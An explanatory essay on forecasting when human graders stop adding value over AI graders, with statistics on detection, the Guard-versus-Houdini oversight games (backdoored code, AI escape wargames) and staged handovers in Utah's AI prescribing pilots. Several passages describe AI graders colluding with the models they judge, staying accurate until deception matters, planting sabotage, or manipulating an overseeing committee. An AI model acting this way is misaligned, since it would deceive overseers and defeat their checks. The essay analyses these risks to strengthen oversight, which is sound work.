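A long record of success is weaker evidence for graders than for weather forecasters. Forecasts don't affect the weather, but developers train models on graders' approval, which can teach the models to make errors that graders miss. An AI grader or a human panel that did well on last year's outputs may therefore do worse on this year's, even if the grader hasn't changed.

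Translation is the closest of the three fields to grading AI outputs, because it has no outcome to measure apart from people's judgments. The useful test in translation was to give the same outputs to better graders with more context, which a developer can do with a small sample. If the better graders see a clear difference between two models and the usual graders see none, only the better graders are still adding useful signal. If neither group sees a difference, the models may be equally good, or both groups may be missing the same errors.

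## Can these indicators predict when to hand oversight over?

The weather records show when forecasters stopped outperforming the machines, but only in hindsight. Developers would like to know in advance so they can plan the handover, which is the decision to let AI graders judge a task without routine human judgments. In principle, they could measure how much people contribute alongside each new AI grader and extend the trend. But that contribution is hardest to measure when it is small, which is when the prediction matters most.

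### Extending the trend

With confidence-based routing, a developer can track the human contribution, which is the share of cases on which people beat the AI grader multiplied by their lead on those cases. In DeepMind's fact-checking study, people led by 10.8 points on 14.6% of the sentences, so the human contribution was 1.6 points. To make a forecast, a developer would repeat the measurement for several generations of AI graders. The table uses invented figures, and its last column assumes five human ratings per case.

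| AI grader | Share where people are better | Their lead | Contribution | Ratings per corrected label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation 1 | 30% | 16 points | 4.8 points | 31 |
| Generation 2 | 25% | 13 points | 3.3 points | 38 |
| Generation 3 | 20% | 11 points | 2.2 points | 45 |
| Generation 4 | 15% | 10 points | 1.5 points | 50 |

A straight line fitted to the human graders' contributions reaches zero soon after generation 5. But the contributions have also fallen by about a third each generation. If that continues, graders will add 1.0 points in generation 5 and 0.7 in generation 6, and their contribution will never quite reach zero. A developer who plans to stop paying graders once they add less than half a point would hand over oversight at generation 5 if the decline is linear, and at generation 7 if it continues at a third per generation.

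It's better to forecast the share and the lead separately, because only the lead affects how many ratings a correction takes. With five ratings per case, a correction takes 50 ratings when the lead is 10 points and 250 when it is 2 points. If the share shrinks and the lead stays at 10 points, the developer needs fewer graders, but each rating is as useful as before. If the lead shrinks to 2 points, human graders may no longer be worth paying for, even if they are slightly better on many cases.

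Human accuracy can change too. The DeepMind crowd workers became more accurate between rounds, so a forecast that assumes human accuracy is constant could predict that people will stop being useful sooner than they do. The cases should also be new outputs from current models, because reusing an old set only shows when people stop being useful for grading older models.

### Why the end is hard to see

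Suppose a person and the AI grader each judge the same hard cases, and a gold label settles who was right. Cases where both are right or both are wrong don't help to decide who is better. If exactly one of them is right on a share d of the cases, the number of cases needed to detect a lead is roughly

n = 7.85 × d / lead²

The 7.85 comes from the usual standards for such a test, which allow a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no lead and require an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The table assumes d is 40%. The last column shows how many cases the AI grader has to process to find enough hard ones, if 15% are hard.

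| People's true lead on hard cases | Hard cases needed | Cases to search through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10.8 points | 270 | 1,800 |
| 5 points | 1,250 | 8,400 |
| 2 points | 7,900 | 52,000 |
| 1 point | 31,000 | 210,000 |

The DeepMind study's 280 low-confidence sentences were about enough to detect the lead it found. Detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many cases. Finding hard cases takes little effort, since only the AI grader has to search for them, but each one needs a gold label from a source more reliable than both the human and AI graders. If an expert takes an hour per case, 1,250 gold labels take 1,250 hours, and a new AI grader may come out before they are finished.

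A developer who runs too small a study will probably find no significant difference, and could mistake this for evidence that people have stopped helping. With 270 hard cases, the margin of error on people's lead is about 7.5 points, so if they were 3 points ahead, their true lead could be anything from −4.5 to 10.5 points. To justify a handover, the developer needs to show that any remaining lead is too small to matter. If the true lead is zero, showing that it is below 2 points takes about 6,200 hard cases.

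The same noise affects the trend. If the developer had measured generation 4 on 270 hard cases, the contribution of 1.5 points would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points. With that much uncertainty, the line and the curve would both be plausible.

Errors in the gold labels can do more damage than noise. Suppose the gold labels are wrong on 5% of the hard cases, people make the same mistakes, and the AI grader gets those cases right. People's measured accuracy on the hard cases is then 5 points too high and the AI grader's is 5 points too low, so people's measured lead is 10 points too high. Collecting more cases wouldn't fix this. A developer could keep seeing a sizable lead long after the real one had gone, particularly once no expert is clearly better than the model.

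This kind of forecast can still show a developer that human graders are contributing less, and it may be good enough for deciding how many to hire next year. It is unlikely to identify the model generation at which they stop contributing.

### Rating the overseer and the overseen

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how likely oversight is to succeed as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to prevent misbehaviour, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. Language models played both roles.

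Each model gets two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for playing Guard and one for playing Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

With equal ratings this is 50%, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while models are too weak to play it, then rise in a straight line, and level off once extra ability no longer helps. Skill at a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy roughly followed this pattern. For the oversight games, they extended the fitted lines to models stronger than any they had tested.

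| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success, 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden killer among them | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side | Guards improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
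| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis barely do | 9.4% |

The success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that makes this overall chance highest.

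Intermediate overseers are useful only if catching misbehaviour is easier than hiding it. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. If the model to be overseen is 400 points above the trusted one, the two are evenly matched, and a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both steps succeed 58% of the time. Three steps give 56%, and four give 52%. With the same gap between the models but no Guard advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

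The estimate for Debate, 51.7%, is the highest of the four but hardly better than guessing, because a judge who flips a coin would be right half the time. In the other three games, random players almost never win.

The low estimate for Backdoor Code relies heavily on extrapolation. In the games the models played, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half the time against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding working ones. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the result partly depends on that model's judgments of plausibility.

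Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified by telling models to misbehave instead of training them to, treating the steps as independent, and assuming that the lines never level off. Chatbot Arena ratings are also an awkward measure of ability for this purpose, because they come from human graders. If those graders can no longer tell the strongest models apart, the measured gap between those models will be too small.

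To forecast a handover from people, researchers would need human Guards to play against the same Houdinis. AI Guards' ratings would rise with each generation, while people's probably wouldn't rise much. The crossing point would show when a typical AI Guard becomes better than a typical person. This could happen well before people stop adding signal, since a panel of people can improve a model's labels even when the model is more accurate than any one of them.

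The paper also considers oversight that has to succeed repeatedly. If each round has a 10% chance of failing and one failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure drops below half after seven rounds. A developer who hands over oversight for one model generation should therefore consider how many later generations will depend on the same arrangement.

### Is greater accuracy enough?

Even a perfect forecast of accuracy wouldn't settle when to hand over, because people disagree about whether accuracy should decide it.

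One view is that AI graders should take over once they are measurably better, because human review that makes verdicts worse is hard to defend as a safety measure. Two earlier studies give this view some support. The physicians in the dermatology study, and the people who researched GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues, would have done at least as well by always accepting the model's answer.

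The main objection is that accuracy on past cases is an average, while safety can depend on rare cases. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains deliberate sabotage. An AI grader that approves all the sabotage and judges everything else correctly is 99.99% accurate. A person who catches half the sabotage but is right 95% of the time overall would look far worse when compared on average accuracy.

AI graders make correlated errors, which suggests that a grader might approve the sabotage because it has the same blind spots as the model it judges. It might also approve the sabotage because it shares that model's aims. In that case, a good record would be weak evidence that the grader can be trusted, since a grader trying to help another model deceive people would have reason to be accurate until the deception mattered.

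People might miss the sabotage too, just as experienced programmers missed planted bugs that CriticGPT caught. A developer can plant sabotage and record who catches it to test whether people provide protection that an AI grader doesn't. This test is weaker evidence about an AI grader that can recognise planted cases, because the grader could behave well only on those.

The disagreement is harder to resolve for questions of value. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who also worked on the DeepMind fact-checking study, debated this with a commenter named Charlie under a forum post about combining human and AI judgments. They argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values. In their view, if nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions for thinking about it, the action isn't in line with human values, regardless of how the AI scored it.

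Charlie replied that people's answers depend on the context, and that people sometimes disagree with their own answers later. Their conclusions can also depend on which books they have read or how someone framed an argument. Bridgers and colleagues would address this by improving the conditions under which people answer, for example by having carefully chosen people deliberate with AI help. Charlie doubts that this would produce a single right answer, and thinks some of the snap judgments that deliberation removes may be an important part of being human.

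Charlie proposes instead that the AI predict what a human committee would decide. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. Charlie adds that this may be safer, because an AI can manipulate a real committee that oversees it.

Bridgers and colleagues replied by asking how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. They accept that people could do much less once someone had shown that they were, but people would have to keep checking because values change and a system can drift. They also worry about systems that collude, deceive or behave differently once deployed.

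This reply seems right, and it considerably narrows the disagreement. Both sides could accept having the AI predict nearly every verdict while a real committee decides a random sample. If 300 sampled predictions all matched the committee, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of predictions were wrong. But that assumes that the AI can't tell which cases the committee will see and that the sample resembles the decisions that matter. The committee would learn little about a decision unlike any in the sample. Charlie's argument is strongest for a distant future in which people have good independent reasons to trust the prediction, but it offers less guidance on how a developer with today's AI graders could get there.

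### Handing over in stages

A developer can also hand over gradually and use each stage to collect evidence for the next. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. It can choose only from approved topical treatments, and severe acne is excluded. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

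1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The boundaries are numbers of patients, which limit how low a rate of serious mistakes the physicians can confirm. If they find no serious mistakes among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit is about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

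Utah began an earlier pilot in January 2026 with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10% of later ones. Counting each class separately is sensible because an AI that handles blood pressure drugs well may still make mistakes with others.

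Randomly checking 10% of renewals will catch a common fault quickly but can miss a rare one. If a fault produces seven bad renewals, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 52%. That chance reaches 90% only after 22 bad renewals, and even if one is sampled, the physician still has to recognise the error.

In the Doctronic pilot, the state also requires the AI to show consistent safety in each phase before the next one can begin, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board. When the AI and the reviewing physician disagree, reviewers analyse the case and score its risk. The state invited the board to look at how often the AI and the physician agree.

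Agreement is a questionable basis for moving to the next stage. A physician who sees the AI's decision before making their own may go along with it, as many graders did in the fact-checking study. Reviewing only the disagreements also misses cases where the physician and the AI are both wrong. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, but if most patients with mild acne get one of a few standard treatments, much of that agreement could be due to chance. A better test would have physicians choose a treatment for some patients without seeing the AI's choice, and then check how the patients did.

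Legal risk can also discourage physicians from disagreeing with an AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient who sued was 56.3% when no AI was involved and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A reviewer who knows this may approve an AI decision they would otherwise have questioned, which would raise the agreement rate without any improvement in the AI.

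### Whether a handover can be reversed

Utah's pilots are easier to stop than a permanent change would be. The Nolla contract (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) lasts 12 months unless the parties extend it. The AI may do only what the company's proposal describes, and all parties must sign any change to the proposal. The company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

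The Utah Department of Commerce requires monthly reports on the Doctronic pilot and can modify or cancel it if it misses its safety benchmarks. In April, 11 of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter urging immediate suspension. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for the first phase, but it wouldn't apply to the later ones.

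A draft law that Utah published in November would count human oversight as "meaningful review" only if a clinician evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient and can change or reject it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Checking a sample or checking afterwards doesn't count, nor does review by a clinician with too little time or information. By that definition, only the first stage of the Nolla pilot has meaningful review, and even that stage could fail if the physicians had to rush. The AI could work in the later stages only under a temporary agreement with the state.

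Stopping a pilot program doesn't undo its mistakes. A physician who reviews a prescription the next day can tell the patient to stop using a cream, but for some drugs that would be too late. Humans should therefore keep reviewing decisions before they take effect for longest in areas where mistakes are hardest to reverse, even if the AI is equally accurate everywhere.

Mistakes in software are easier to undo, since programmers can usually restore the previous version. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI systems to help build their successors, known as recursive self-improvement, was a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements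 can be true, because AI can speed up work that people still direct.

The 88% measures how often people take part, so a fall towards zero wouldn't by itself show that a company should hand oversight over. The number could fall because AI no longer needs people or because they have stopped looking carefully. To find out which, a company could let AI complete a random selection of low-risk changes alone and compare how many later need fixing. If 2% of changes need fixing with people involved and 3% without, about 3,800 changes in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A large software company could collect that many quickly, and bugs reported by users would give it a measure that doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. Users might never report a deliberately hidden backdoor, though, so the company would still need to plant some and see whether anyone catches them.
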